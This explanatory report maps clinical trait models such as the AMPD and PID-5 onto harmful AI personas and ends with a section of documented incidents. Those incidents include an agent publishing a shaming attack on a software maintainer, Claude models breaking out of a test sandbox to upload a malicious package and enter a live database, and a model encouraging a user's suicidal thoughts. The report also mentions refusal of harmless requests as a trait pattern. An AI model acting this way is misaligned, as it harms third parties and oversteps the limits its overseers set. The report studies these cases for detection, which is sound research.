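# Clinical trait models of personality pathology as a way to describe and detect harmful AI personas

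## What do clinical trait models measure, and what is an AI persona?

Clinical trait models of personality pathology describe a disordered personality by how strongly it shows a few broad traits, such as antagonism (manipulation, deceit, grandiosity) and disinhibition (impulsive, irresponsible behaviour). Clinicians developed them to replace the older practice of sorting patients into separate disorders. Such models now appear in two official manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (fifth edition, DSM-5) and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (eleventh revision, ICD-11).

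Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show recognisable patterns of character in their output. Developers train them to write as a helpful assistant, but sometimes the text becomes deceitful, callous or reckless. Researchers need ways to name and measure these changes, and several groups have turned to psychology for both. They have given language models personality questionnaires and trained models to write like a narcissist or a psychopath. Whether clinical traits can organise the search for harmful personas depends partly on what the traits measure in people and partly on what a persona is.

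### Why clinicians moved from categories to degrees

Section II, the main body of DSM-5, lists ten personality disorders, including the antisocial, narcissistic and borderline types. Each has its own checklist, and a patient who meets enough of the items receives the diagnosis. The disorders overlap a good deal in patients, although the manual defines them as distinct conditions. Clark, Ro and colleagues (2024), in *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence*, interviewed 305 psychiatric outpatients and 302 community residents who had scored above the threshold on a screening test for personality disorder. Thirty of these people met the criteria for narcissistic disorder. Of those thirty, 40% (twelve people) also met the criteria for antisocial disorder, 26.7% for obsessive–compulsive personality disorder and 16.7% for schizotypal disorder. The same twelve people made up only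 24% of those with antisocial disorder, because that group was larger, at 50 people.

Two patients with the same diagnosis can also differ greatly. Borderline disorder requires at least five of nine criteria, which allows 256 combinations, and two borderline patients may share only one criterion. Clark and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 between criteria for the same disorder, which is low for supposed signs of one condition. Their average for Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the items of a scale rise and fall together, was 0.67.

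Diagnostic categories also need a cutoff, which can separate patients who are much alike. A patient who meets five criteria for borderline personality disorder has the disorder and one who meets four does not, though the two may differ little. John Oldham, a psychiatrist who co-chaired the group that proposed a dimensional model for DSM-5, compares personality traits to blood pressure, which everybody has. In *The Dimensions of Personality*, Oldham (2026) says that too much or maybe too little of a given trait could become a problem. A score on a continuous scale can also rise before it reaches any threshold, which is one reason dimensions might appeal to someone monitoring a system over time.

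### The Alternative DSM-5 Model

Oldham's group recommended its dimensional model in 2013, but the Association's trustees did not accept it as a replacement. They put it in Section III of the manual, among "Emerging Measures and Models", according to Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Steering Committee Considers Dimensional Approach to Personality Disorders* (2024). It is therefore called the Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders, or AMPD. The manual labels its two main parts Criterion A and Criterion B.

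Criterion A concerns how well a personality works at all. The clinician looks at four elements, two of which concern the self and two relations with other people. Clark (2025), in *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, breaks them down as follows:

- **Identity** covers a clear sense of where oneself ends and others begin, an accurate view of one's own worth, and the ability to tolerate and regulate emotion.
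- **Self-direction** covers workable goals, appropriate personal standards, and the capacity to reflect productively on one's own experience.
- **Empathy** covers an understanding of other people's motives and perspectives, and an awareness of how one's own actions affect them.
- **Intimacy** covers lasting, close relationships, and the wish to have them on cooperative terms.

The clinician rates each element from 0 (little or no impairment) to 4 (extreme impairment), and a diagnosis requires a rating of at least 2 (moderate impairment). *The associations between personality functioning (Criterion A) and pathological personality traits* explains that DSM-5 treats this impairment as the core feature of all personality disorders and uses its degree to determine severity.

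Criterion B describes the form a person's personality problems take, using five broad traits, called domains, with 25 narrower traits, called facets, beneath them. Negative affectivity covers frequent and intense anxiety, mood swings and insecurity. Detachment covers withdrawal, avoidance of intimacy and lack of pleasure. Antagonism covers manipulativeness, deceitfulness, grandiosity and callousness. Disinhibition covers impulsive, irresponsible and distractible behaviour. Psychoticism covers odd beliefs, unusual perceptions and eccentric behaviour. Its name is slightly misleading, because a person can score high on this domain without having a psychotic illness.

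A high trait score is not enough to diagnose a disorder. The diagnosis requires both at least one trait in the pathological range (Criterion B) and the impairment described in Criterion A. Under five further criteria, the pattern must be fairly inflexible across situations and fairly stable since adolescence or early adulthood, and it must not be better explained by another mental disorder, a drug, a medical condition, a stage of development or a cultural setting. A salesman may be quite manipulative and still keep his friends, his goals and a realistic view of himself. A clinician using the AMPD would record the trait but not diagnose a disorder. A researcher who gives a language model a trait questionnaire is therefore assessing only Criterion B, not anything like the impairment in Criterion A.

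The AMPD also keeps six of the ten old disorders and redefines them as combinations of impairments and facets. Antisocial disorder, for instance, draws its facets from antagonism and disinhibition. The old problems remained after this change. In the sample of Clark and colleagues, the rebuilt disorders had the same average alpha as the old ones, 0.67, and the average correlation between their traits was only somewhat better, at 0.34. However, the reasons for these problems are now easier to see. Antisocial disorder is the most coherent of the six, with an alpha of 0.86, because its facets come from just two domains, which correlate at 0.61. Borderline disorder draws on three domains and is less coherent. Antagonism and disinhibition tend to occur together in people, but we should not assume in advance that language models will or won't show the same pattern.

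Clark considers the six disorders an unnecessary complication and would drop them. Clark is an advocate for this change and chairs the workgroup that has been drafting a dimensional replacement for Section II. By May 2024 the workgroup was also recommending a single diagnosis called "personality disorder". The committee that oversees revisions of the manual later approved a draft proposal, which still needed final approval from the Association (Oldham, *Personality Disorders Update*, 2025). In August 2026 the workgroup was still developing its recommendations for the next edition. The model is therefore an official option for clinicians and researchers, while the ten categories remain the standard.

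### How the PID-5 turns answers into scores

The usual instrument for Criterion B is the Personality Inventory for DSM-5 (PID-5), a self-report questionnaire with 220 statements. Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale, scored 0 to 3, which *Maladaptive personality traits may link childhood trauma history to current internalizing symptoms* describes as running from "Very False or Often False" to "Very True or Often True".

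A facet score is the mean of the answers to that facet's items. If somebody answers five statements about manipulating others with 2, 2, 1, 2 and 2, the sum is 9 and the mean 1.8. A domain score is in turn the mean of three core facets. For antagonism these are manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity, so a person with facet scores of 1.8, 2.1 and 0.9 gets

antagonism = (1.8 + 2.1 + 0.9) / 3 = 1.6

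on a scale whose top is 3. The arithmetic is simple, but it has consequences for anyone who wants to read the result. Somebody who boasts constantly and seldom lies might have 0.9 for manipulativeness, 0.9 for deceitfulness and 3.0 for grandiosity, and would also come out at 1.6. These are two rather different people, and if the worry is deception then only the facets tell them apart.

The antagonism domain score does not include callousness. The AMPD places callousness under antagonism, along with hostility and attention seeking, but as an additional facet outside the core three. The PID-5 has items for it, but a researcher who reports only the five domain scores leaves that information out. Clark cites a review that compared the PID-5 with other trait measures and identified 13 maladaptive traits that it covers poorly, including greediness, domineeringness and rudeness, which would belong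 to antagonism, and norm violation, which would belong to disinhibition.

An average score of 1.6 also has no fixed clinical meaning. In the interview study by Clark and colleagues, trained interviewers rated each facet from 0 to 3 and counted a 2 or above as pathological. That cut-off was for an interviewer's judgement of a whole facet, so one cannot simply apply it to an average of a person's own answers. How well such scores predict what people do is a question of validity, which has a large literature of its own.

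### The neighbouring models

ICD-11 reverses the priorities of the AMPD. It requires the clinician to establish a disturbance of personality and grade it as mild, moderate or severe, with "personality difficulty" as a level below the threshold. Trait labels are optional. Clark attributes the difference to the ICD having to serve all member states of the World Health Organization, including countries where psychiatrists are rare and general health workers or traditional healers provide most of the care.

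Four of the five ICD-11 traits match AMPD traits, though ICD-11 calls antagonism dissociality. Its fifth trait is anankastia, which is rigid perfectionism and tight control over one's own emotions and behaviour. The AMPD includes rigid perfectionism only as a facet. ICD-11 has no psychoticism trait because it groups schizotypal disorder with schizophrenia and related conditions. An international group has since produced a 36-item short form of the PID-5 that covers all six domains of the two manuals.

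The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) covers much more than personality. A consortium of researchers builds it from data on which symptoms occur together, regardless of which disorder the manuals assign them to. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* describes a hierarchy with over 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness, at the bottom, six broad spectra above them, and a general factor at the top with features common to all psychopathology. The spectra "largely mirror" the personality domains of the AMPD and ICD-11, according to *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*. Between the spectra and the general factor is a level of superspectra. *Examining the role of personality functioning in a hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology* places antagonism and disinhibition in a superspectrum called externalising, and detachment and thought disorder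 in another. HiTOP's structure therefore includes the correlation between antagonism and disinhibition.

All of these traits are related to normal personality traits. The standard description of normal personality is the Big Five, or five-factor model, which consists of neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. *Childhood Traumatic Experiences and Dimensional Models of Personality Disorder* describes the AMPD domains as maladaptive extremes of these five traits. Four of the domains correspond well to Big Five traits, but psychoticism does so less well.

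| AMPD domain | Facets that make up its score | ICD-11 trait | HiTOP spectrum | Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affectivity | Emotional lability, anxiousness, separation insecurity | Negative affectivity | Internalising | High neuroticism |
| Detachment | Withdrawal, anhedonia (lack of pleasure), intimacy avoidance | Detachment | Detachment | Low extraversion |
| Antagonism | Manipulativeness, deceitfulness, grandiosity | Dissociality | Antagonistic externalising | Low agreeableness |
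| Disinhibition | Irresponsibility, impulsivity, distractibility | Disinhibition | Disinhibited externalising | Low conscientiousness |
| Psychoticism | Unusual beliefs and experiences, eccentricity, perceptual dysregulation | None | Thought disorder | Openness, a loose and disputed match |
| None | None | Anankastia | None of its own | High conscientiousness |

HiTOP's sixth spectrum, the somatoform one, concerns bodily complaints and has no counterpart among the personality domains.

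### Where the Dark Triad fits

Most experiments that deliberately gave a language model a harmful character used the Dark Triad instead of these clinical models. The Dark Triad is a set of three traits that psychologists measure by degree in the general population, not as diagnoses. Machiavellianism is a cynical and calculating readiness to manipulate others. Narcissism in this sense means grandiosity, entitlement and a desire for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive thrill-seeking. The Short Dark Triad (SD3), a common questionnaire for these traits, has 27 items, nine for each trait.

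In the AMPD, the Dark Triad falls mostly within antagonism. Machiavellianism corresponds to manipulativeness and deceitfulness, narcissism to grandiosity and attention seeking, and the cold side of psychopathy to callousness. The impulsive side of psychopathy falls under disinhibition, which includes impulsivity, irresponsibility and risk taking. DSM-5 has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy, but the AMPD offers it as a specifier, an extra label on antisocial personality disorder that reflects interpersonal traits such as manipulation and superficial charm, as *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier* explains.

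The Dark Triad matches the clinical domains only approximately. Machiavellianism implies patience and planning, which fit poorly with the disinhibition typical of psychopathy. More importantly, the triad omits detachment, negative affectivity, psychoticism and anankastia. Researchers who induce all three dark traits in a language model have therefore tested one clinical domain fairly thoroughly and a second in part, but have learned little about the rest of the AMPD.

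### How a language model comes to have a persona

A language model is a program that computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, in a stage called pretraining. That writing contains the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, and to predict a pirate's next line well, the model has to learn something about how pirates talk. After pretraining, the model therefore has no voice of its own and can continue a text in almost any voice.

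Developers create the assistant in a second stage, post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods. Developers fine-tune the model on selected conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers by how much people would probably like them, and they may train the model against a written specification of the desired character. The resulting model is very good at predicting what one specific character, the helpful assistant, would write.

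A persona is a recognisable pattern of character in a model's outputs. The term doesn't imply that there are feelings or a self behind the text. Researchers can locate personas inside the model, at least in the three that Lu and colleagues examined: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from *consultant* to *ghost*, and wrote five instructions for each. They then asked the model the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. While the model wrote its answers, they recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes a text. The activations at one point in the network can be treated as a position in a space of many dimensions. They averaged the positions for each role to get that role's vector.

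Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions in which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to sober ones such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the sober end, 0.03 away on a scale from 0 to 1 across all the roles. On the other leading directions it fell near the middle. The main direction also appeared in the version of Gemma from before post-training, which suggests that developers assemble the assistant from characters already in the pretraining text. But for that check the researchers fed the earlier version answers that the finished one had written, so the result shows that the earlier version can represent these characters, not how it would have portrayed them.

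When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles, *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* fell on the assistant's side and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* on the other. To a clinician, the first group may suggest low disinhibition and low negative affectivity, but these are everyday adjectives and nobody scored them against the AMPD. *Narcissist* was among the roles least like the assistant in both Gemma and Llama, but *poet* was about as far away, so distance from the assistant is not a measure of harmfulness. The results may also differ in the leading systems of 2026, which are well ahead of the three models tested.

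### Three ways in which the persona can change

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant persona. The persona may change because of a conversation, training or deliberate design.

Persona drift is a model's unrequested movement away from its default assistant persona. It typically happens within one conversation, without any change to the model's weights. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress, gradually moved away from the assistant's usual region of activation space, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A new conversation starts from the default persona again.

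Training can also have side effects on a model's character. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which developers fine-tune a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, and the model then behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the new persona is present in every later conversation until someone retrains the model.

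An induced persona is one that someone produced on purpose. The easiest way is to prompt the model to answer as a ruthless manipulator. A more lasting way is to fine-tune it on answers that such a manipulator would give. Emergent misalignment involves the same technique, but with a different intention and choice of data. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. A vector that corresponds to a trait is called a persona vector, and adding more of it generally strengthens the trait. Lu and colleagues steered their models away from the assistant persona and asked them questions such as "Who are you?" Slight steering made the models take on their assigned roles more fully, while strong steering often made them answer in a mystical, theatrical style.

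The distinction affects how much an experiment can prove. If a researcher instructs a model to be narcissistic and a detector then finds narcissism, the detector has recognised a performance based on human writing about narcissists. A persona that arises by accident in training, or forty turns into a distressing conversation, need not resemble that writing. Much of the evidence comes from induced personas because the researcher knows the right answer in advance, but they are stand-ins for the cases that people most want to catch.

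### Reading a persona from inside and outside

Researchers can look for a persona in a model's activations or in its text. Role vectors and persona vectors use the activations, and they require researchers to decide beforehand which trait to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't require that decision. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which may be active at any moment. Each direction is a feature, and researchers work out what it represents from the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature may track a trait, such as sarcasm or deceit, that nobody had thought to specify.

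Character is only part of what a model's activations contain. The persona directions that Lu and colleagues found accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across a large sample of ordinary chat responses. The rest probably reflected the content and syntax of the responses.

Researchers commonly assess the text itself with an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs according to written instructions. Lu and colleagues used one to sort answers by whether the model fully took on the role, showed some of the role's attributes but still identified itself as an AI, or did not take on the role. They built their vectors only from answers that the judge had accepted as in character, so the vectors depend on the judge's ratings. If a judge mistakes bluntness for callousness, the error goes into the vector, and later agreement between the vector and the judge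 is weaker evidence than it looks.

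## How well do these models work for people?

Psychologists have tested the PID-5 on patients, students and community residents in many countries. They find that its scales are internally consistent and that its five domains reappear in most samples. The evidence that people's scores agree with how others describe them is weaker, and antagonism in particular has been hard to infer from ordinary speech.

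### Structure and consistency

The five domains came partly from theory and partly from data. According to *The Psychometric Properties of the French Version of the Personality Inventory*, the DSM-5 workgroup started with 37 facet descriptions and six domains, one of them compulsivity. After about a thousand people had answered the trial questions, 25 facets and five domains remained. Compulsivity was no longer a separate domain, though ICD-11 has a similar one, anankastia. So the number of domains depends partly on which questions the workgroup asked and how it analysed the answers.

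Later researchers used factor analysis to check whether the same grouping appears in new samples. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why certain answers rise and fall together. *Personality Inventory for DSM-5 in China* reports that the answers of 3,550 undergraduates and 406 patients supported the 25 facets and their arrangement under broader domains. Clark and colleagues quote a review of more than 200 articles on the AMPD that found "largely consistent latent structures", so the facets mostly group under the domains the model assigns them to.

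Internal consistency is good. In the Chinese samples, the average Cronbach's alpha for the facets was 0.76 among students and 0.81 among patients, and for the domains it was 0.89 and 0.91. *The Personality Inventory for DSM-5 Short Form (PID-5-SF)* reports similar averages for a 100-item version in one Norwegian sample, with 0.80 for facets and 0.87 for domains. However, a high alpha only means that the items have something in common. Five statements about enjoying admiration would have a high alpha whether the scale was called "grandiosity" or "leadership".

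Interviewers can also rate the traits. To test whether they agree, Clark and colleagues had a second interviewer re-rate 54 recorded interviews. The interviewers agreed well on the overall severity of the traits (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), but only moderately on whether a person met Criterion B. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 when interviewers made an overall judgement and 0.39 when the researchers derived the answer from the individual ratings. Agreement was lower on Criterion B because a single trait in the pathological range is enough to meet it. Two interviewers who differ by one point on one facet can therefore disagree about the criterion while describing the person almost identically.

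### Stability, informants and outcomes

Maladaptive traits seem to be less stable than normal ones. *The associations between personality functioning (Criterion A) and pathological personality traits* notes this as one argument for replacing the AMPD's traits with the Big Five. People also vary from day to day. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) had 108 adults report their symptoms every evening for two or three weeks. They separated each person's average from the daily variation around it, which a one-time questionnaire cannot do.

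Ringwald and colleagues cite pooled correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between people's reports of their own psychopathology and reports about them from informants, usually friends or relatives. Squaring these correlations means that either report accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the other. The figures cover psychopathology in general, not just the PID-5. When the two reports differ, it isn't obvious which to trust. A friend may see rudeness that the person doesn't notice, but a practised liar may deceive both the friend and the psychologist.

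The review that Clark and colleagues quote found substantial correlations between the AMPD and other clinically relevant measures, but only "some evidence" that the model adds information beyond the traditional diagnoses. Many of these comparisons relate one measure of a person's problems to another, which is useful but a weaker test than predicting who will lose a job or commit an offence.

### Norms, cut-offs and distorted answers

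A raw PID-5 score becomes informative when one knows what other people score. Psychologists therefore give the questionnaire to a large reference sample and express each score as a distance from the sample's average. A common format is the T score, which sets the average at 50 and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) at 10:

T = 50 + 10 × (score − average) / standard deviation

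A norm is always relative to a population, so a researcher has to say which one. For example, if the general population averages 0.6 on antagonism with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 1.6 becomes a T score of 70, which is unusually high. Compared with a group of patients who average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same score becomes a T score of 60. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

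Choosing a cut-off also means deciding how many missed cases and false alarms to accept. Small changes in the rule can greatly change how many people meet it. In Clark and colleagues' sample of 607 people, 48.3% met Criterion A when interviewers judged impairment as a whole. When at least two of the four elements had to reach moderate impairment, 38.1% met it, or about 60 fewer people.

The value of a cut-off also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a test catches 80% of people with a personality disorder and wrongly flags 20% of those without one. In a sample like Clark's, where about half the people have a disorder, nearly four in five flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in five if only 5% had a disorder.

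All of this assumes that people answer carefully and honestly. The PID-5 was published without scales to check that, but researchers later built some from its items. An inconsistency scale uses pairs of statements with nearly the same meaning and adds up the differences between the two answers. If somebody picks among the four options at random, the answers will differ by an average of 1.25 points per pair, or 25 points over twenty pairs. A careful reader's total will be much lower. An over-reporting scale counts strong agreement with statements that even patients rarely endorse, which may indicate exaggeration. Under-reporting scales are meant to identify people who deny faults that nearly everyone has.

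A person who lies consistently will pass the inconsistency scale, and an under-reporting scale can mistake an unusually decent person for a faker. These checks are weakest for antagonism, because deceitfulness is one of its facets. A language model could also answer very consistently, but that alone would not show that its answers predict its behaviour.

### Does impairment add anything to the traits?

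Critics of the AMPD say that impairment (Criterion A) and traits (Criterion B) overlap so much that the traits alone would be enough. Jens Thimm's meta-analysis of 44 studies found correlations between overall impairment and the five trait domains of 0.44 for antagonism, 0.55 for disinhibition, 0.57 for psychoticism, 0.63 for negative affectivity and 0.64 for detachment. Clark and colleagues add that Criterion B almost always improves predictions made from Criterion A, while results are mixed on whether Criterion A improves predictions made from Criterion B.

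The overlap has several possible causes. Some of the questions are alike. For example, the measures of identity and depressivity both ask about self-esteem. Most of the studies also used self-report for both criteria, which can inflate a correlation, although Thimm found no clear difference when clinicians rated the impairment instead. Impairment may also lead to a trait or result from one. A person who lacks the capacity for empathy may become callous, and a person who withdraws from everyone may lose the capacity for intimacy.

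Defenders of Criterion A reply that pathological traits also occur in other mental disorders, sometimes to a greater degree, so traits alone cannot distinguish a personality disorder from other disorders. But Clark and colleagues point out that current measures of Criterion A have the same weakness. A more theoretical defence is that identity includes how people make sense of their own lives, which no list of traits covers. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab goes further in *What Is Disordered in a Personality Disorder?* (2026). He argues that these conditions are primarily disturbances in how people relate to themselves and others, not disorders of personality as a whole.

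The case for dropping Criterion A looks weakest for antagonism. Of the five trait domains, antagonism has the lowest correlation with impairment, and the correlations for two of its core facets are even lower, at 0.26 for manipulativeness and 0.31 for grandiosity. Manipulativeness therefore shares only about 7% of its variation with impairment. Many manipulative people apparently function well enough by the standards of Criterion A, though a high trait score may still be a good guide to whether other people should be careful.

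### How far do the domains blur together?

People who score high on one pathological trait tend to score high on others. One explanation is a general factor, a single dimension of personality trouble that raises all the scores. Thimm thinks this factor probably helps explain why impairment correlates with nearly every trait. *The Fate of Borderline Pathology in Dimensional Classification Systems* describes a test of the ICD-11 traits in which dissociality and disinhibition merged into one broad factor, which also correlated with negative affectivity. The researchers who ran the test speculated that they had found a general factor.

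Antagonism and disinhibition correlated at 0.61 in Clark and colleagues' sample. If a general factor alone explained this, each domain would have to correlate with that factor at about 0.78, since 0.78 × 0.78 is about 0.61. But a narrower externalising factor, shared by these two domains and not by the others, would produce the same correlation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to check whether detachment and negative affectivity rise as well.

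The trait profiles distinguish between disorders to some extent. Clark and colleagues cite a study that compared counts of each disorder's AMPD traits with the traditional criteria. The average correlation was 0.63 for matching disorders, and the median was 0.25 for disorders that did not match. But Ringwald and colleagues found that people's daily self-reports also correlated strongly with several non-matching domains on a questionnaire from the start of the study. A high antagonism score is therefore easier to interpret when the other domains are low.

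### Why few clinicians use the model

Clark and colleagues found very little evidence that clinicians use the AMPD, except perhaps in clinics that train psychologists. American insurers pay according to the older categories, and the PID-5 is free but takes time to score. Most research still uses the older categories too, and borderline disorder alone accounted for 47% of recent publications on personality disorder.

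In Clark and colleagues' data, the AMPD and the traditional system mostly diagnosed the same people, which should reassure any clinicians who fear that a new model would diagnose different ones. Of the participants, 54.5% had some personality disorder under the traditional system and 48.9% under the AMPD. About 9% had one only under the traditional system and 4% only under the AMPD, so the two agreed on about 87% of people. Chance alone would give about 50% agreement, which makes kappa (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.74. Agreement on particular disorders was much lower, with an average kappa of 0.41. Nearly 40% of those with a traditional diagnosis fitted none of the ten specific disorders, and for them a trait profile would be more informative than the residual label they received.

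In August 2026, the AMPD was still officially only an alternative. *Personality disorder in DSM-5*, an oral history, traces its exclusion from the main text partly to disagreement about what counts as validation. According to Oldham, the official draft replacement resembles the AMPD but puts more weight on impairment in the sense of self and in relationships. These impairments make up Criterion A, which trait questionnaires leave out.

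The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a manual with levels of severity and with features that cut across diagnoses. Both ideas suit a dimensional model, but the announcement does not mention the AMPD. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the Association has set no strict timeline for the next edition.

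### Reading personality from speech

Traits can help with AI personas only if someone can recognise them in text. *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews* (Oltmanns, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on interviews with 1,409 older adults from St. Louis. A follow-up on the same interviews, *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* (Hussain, Ma and colleagues, 2026), reports that people aged 55 to 64 described their lives from age 18 onward in four chapters. Transcripts averaged about 2,500 words.

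Oltmanns and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict from the transcripts people's scores on a Big Five questionnaire and their results from a diagnostic interview for the traditional personality disorders. On test interviews, the predicted Big Five scores correlated with their questionnaire scores at above 0.40. The predictions also correlated with informants' ratings, so the model had picked up more than people's opinions of themselves. It did worse on the diagnostic categories, with moderate success only for borderline disorder.

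This result favours dimensions over categories, but it may simply reflect how few people in a community sample have any given personality disorder, which leaves a model few cases to learn from. The study also measured normal traits rather than the AMPD's pathological ones. Stone-Bury and Segal (2025), in *A Conjoint Exploratory Factor Analysis of Normative and Pathological Personality Traits*, found strong correlations between the two sets of traits in 200 older adults, so the result probably carries over to the AMPD's traits to some extent. But low agreeableness is not the same as antagonism, since a quarrelsome person may be honest.

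Ringwald and colleagues tested pathological traits directly, using language models with no special training for the task. Each day, participants recorded a diary entry of about one minute on that day's most significant event. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then rated every transcript from 0 to 100 on five domains: negative affectivity, detachment, antagonism, disinhibition and anankastia. The researchers averaged the six models' ratings. Across people, these combined ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with self-reports, about the same as informants' ratings have. For day-to-day changes within a person, the average correlation was 0.28.

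Antagonism was a partial exception. The models' ratings of it agreed somewhat with self-reports but correlated below 0.15 with clinical interviewers' ratings, compared with 0.36 for negative affectivity. Participants' own daily reports of antagonism agreed no better with the interviews, so the weak agreement is not due only to the language models. Self-reported antagonism was also more strongly associated with narcissism and impulsivity than the models' ratings were. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention antagonistic behaviour when they talk about their day, but will disclose it when asked.

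## Which harmful AI behaviours do the clinical traits describe?

Developers often keep a transcript of every command a language model ran, which is a fuller record of behaviour than a person's diary. Several harmful episodes are now public in some detail, so one can examine how well a clinical trait describes them.

The table pairs each trait with behaviour one might look for in a model. The pairings are an interpretation, because the manuals define the traits for people and no study seems to have scored AI incidents against them.

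| Trait | Most relevant facets | Possible behaviour in a model (interpretation) | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonism | Manipulativeness, grandiosity, hostility, callousness | Pressuring or smearing someone who stands in the way of a task | An agent's attack on a software maintainer |
| Disinhibition | Risk taking, irresponsibility, impulsivity | Dangerous actions without a check on whether they are authorised | Break-ins by Claude models during tests |
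| Negative affectivity | Anxiousness, emotional lability, depressivity, perseveration | Self-abasing text and drastic steps after failure | Gemini's loops of 2025 |
| Detachment | Withdrawal, restricted affectivity, anhedonia | Cold or minimal-effort replies | Induced examples only |
| Psychoticism | Unusual beliefs, eccentricity | Bizarre claims that survive contrary evidence | Weak analogies only |
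| Anankastia | Perfectionism, emotional and behavioural constraint | Refusal of harmless requests, rule-following past the point of usefulness | One agent's account of itself |

### Antagonism

In early 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. (An agent is a language model that can use software tools with little supervision.) Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then researched him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the incident, describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

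Manipulativeness and hostility both describe the attack well, but hostility is not one of the three core facets, so the antagonism domain score would not reflect it. The post also contained false statements, but these may have been errors rather than deceit.

Grandiosity has a simpler source in the agent's personality file. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that stores this file as editable text. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The rest was fairly tame, and included an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file itself, and its anonymous operator claimed not to know when some of the combative lines had appeared. If the operator wrote them, the persona was at least partly induced. If the agent added them, the change is closer to persona drift, except that it would persist from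 one session to the next.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else. A clinician would hesitate to infer a trait from one episode, since a trait is a pattern across many situations, but this one episode still did damage. In an earlier post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent.

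### Disinhibition

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had given the models security exercises that required hacking a fictional target and retrieving a hidden piece of text. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

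The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model reached the internet after about 30 actions and soon decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and wait for the target to install it. It spent most of the run's nearly 1,900 actions getting the necessary accounts, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably run by security companies that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

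Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. Recklessness matches the risk-taking facet of disinhibition, which the manual defines partly as reckless pursuit of a goal whatever the danger. Impulsivity fits badly because it means acting on the spur of the moment without a plan, whereas Mythos 5 pursued one plan for most of its run. Risk taking does not count towards the disinhibition score, so a reckless model could still score low if it is patient and focused.

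The biased reasoning is harder to match to a trait. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of actions. Deceitfulness, a facet of antagonism, may not fit, because Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and the model never tried to hide its actions. Some evidence does point towards deceitfulness. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

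Anthropic also tested whether better evidence would have stopped the model. The researchers went back to the point where it was about to commit to the upload, edited the transcript to make the target look more real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations that acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the permitted environment stayed at around 45%, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

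The other two models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised its environment was real, though it carried on in most reruns. All three models might get the same rating for risk taking, but a developer would have to correct different things in each.

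### Negative affectivity

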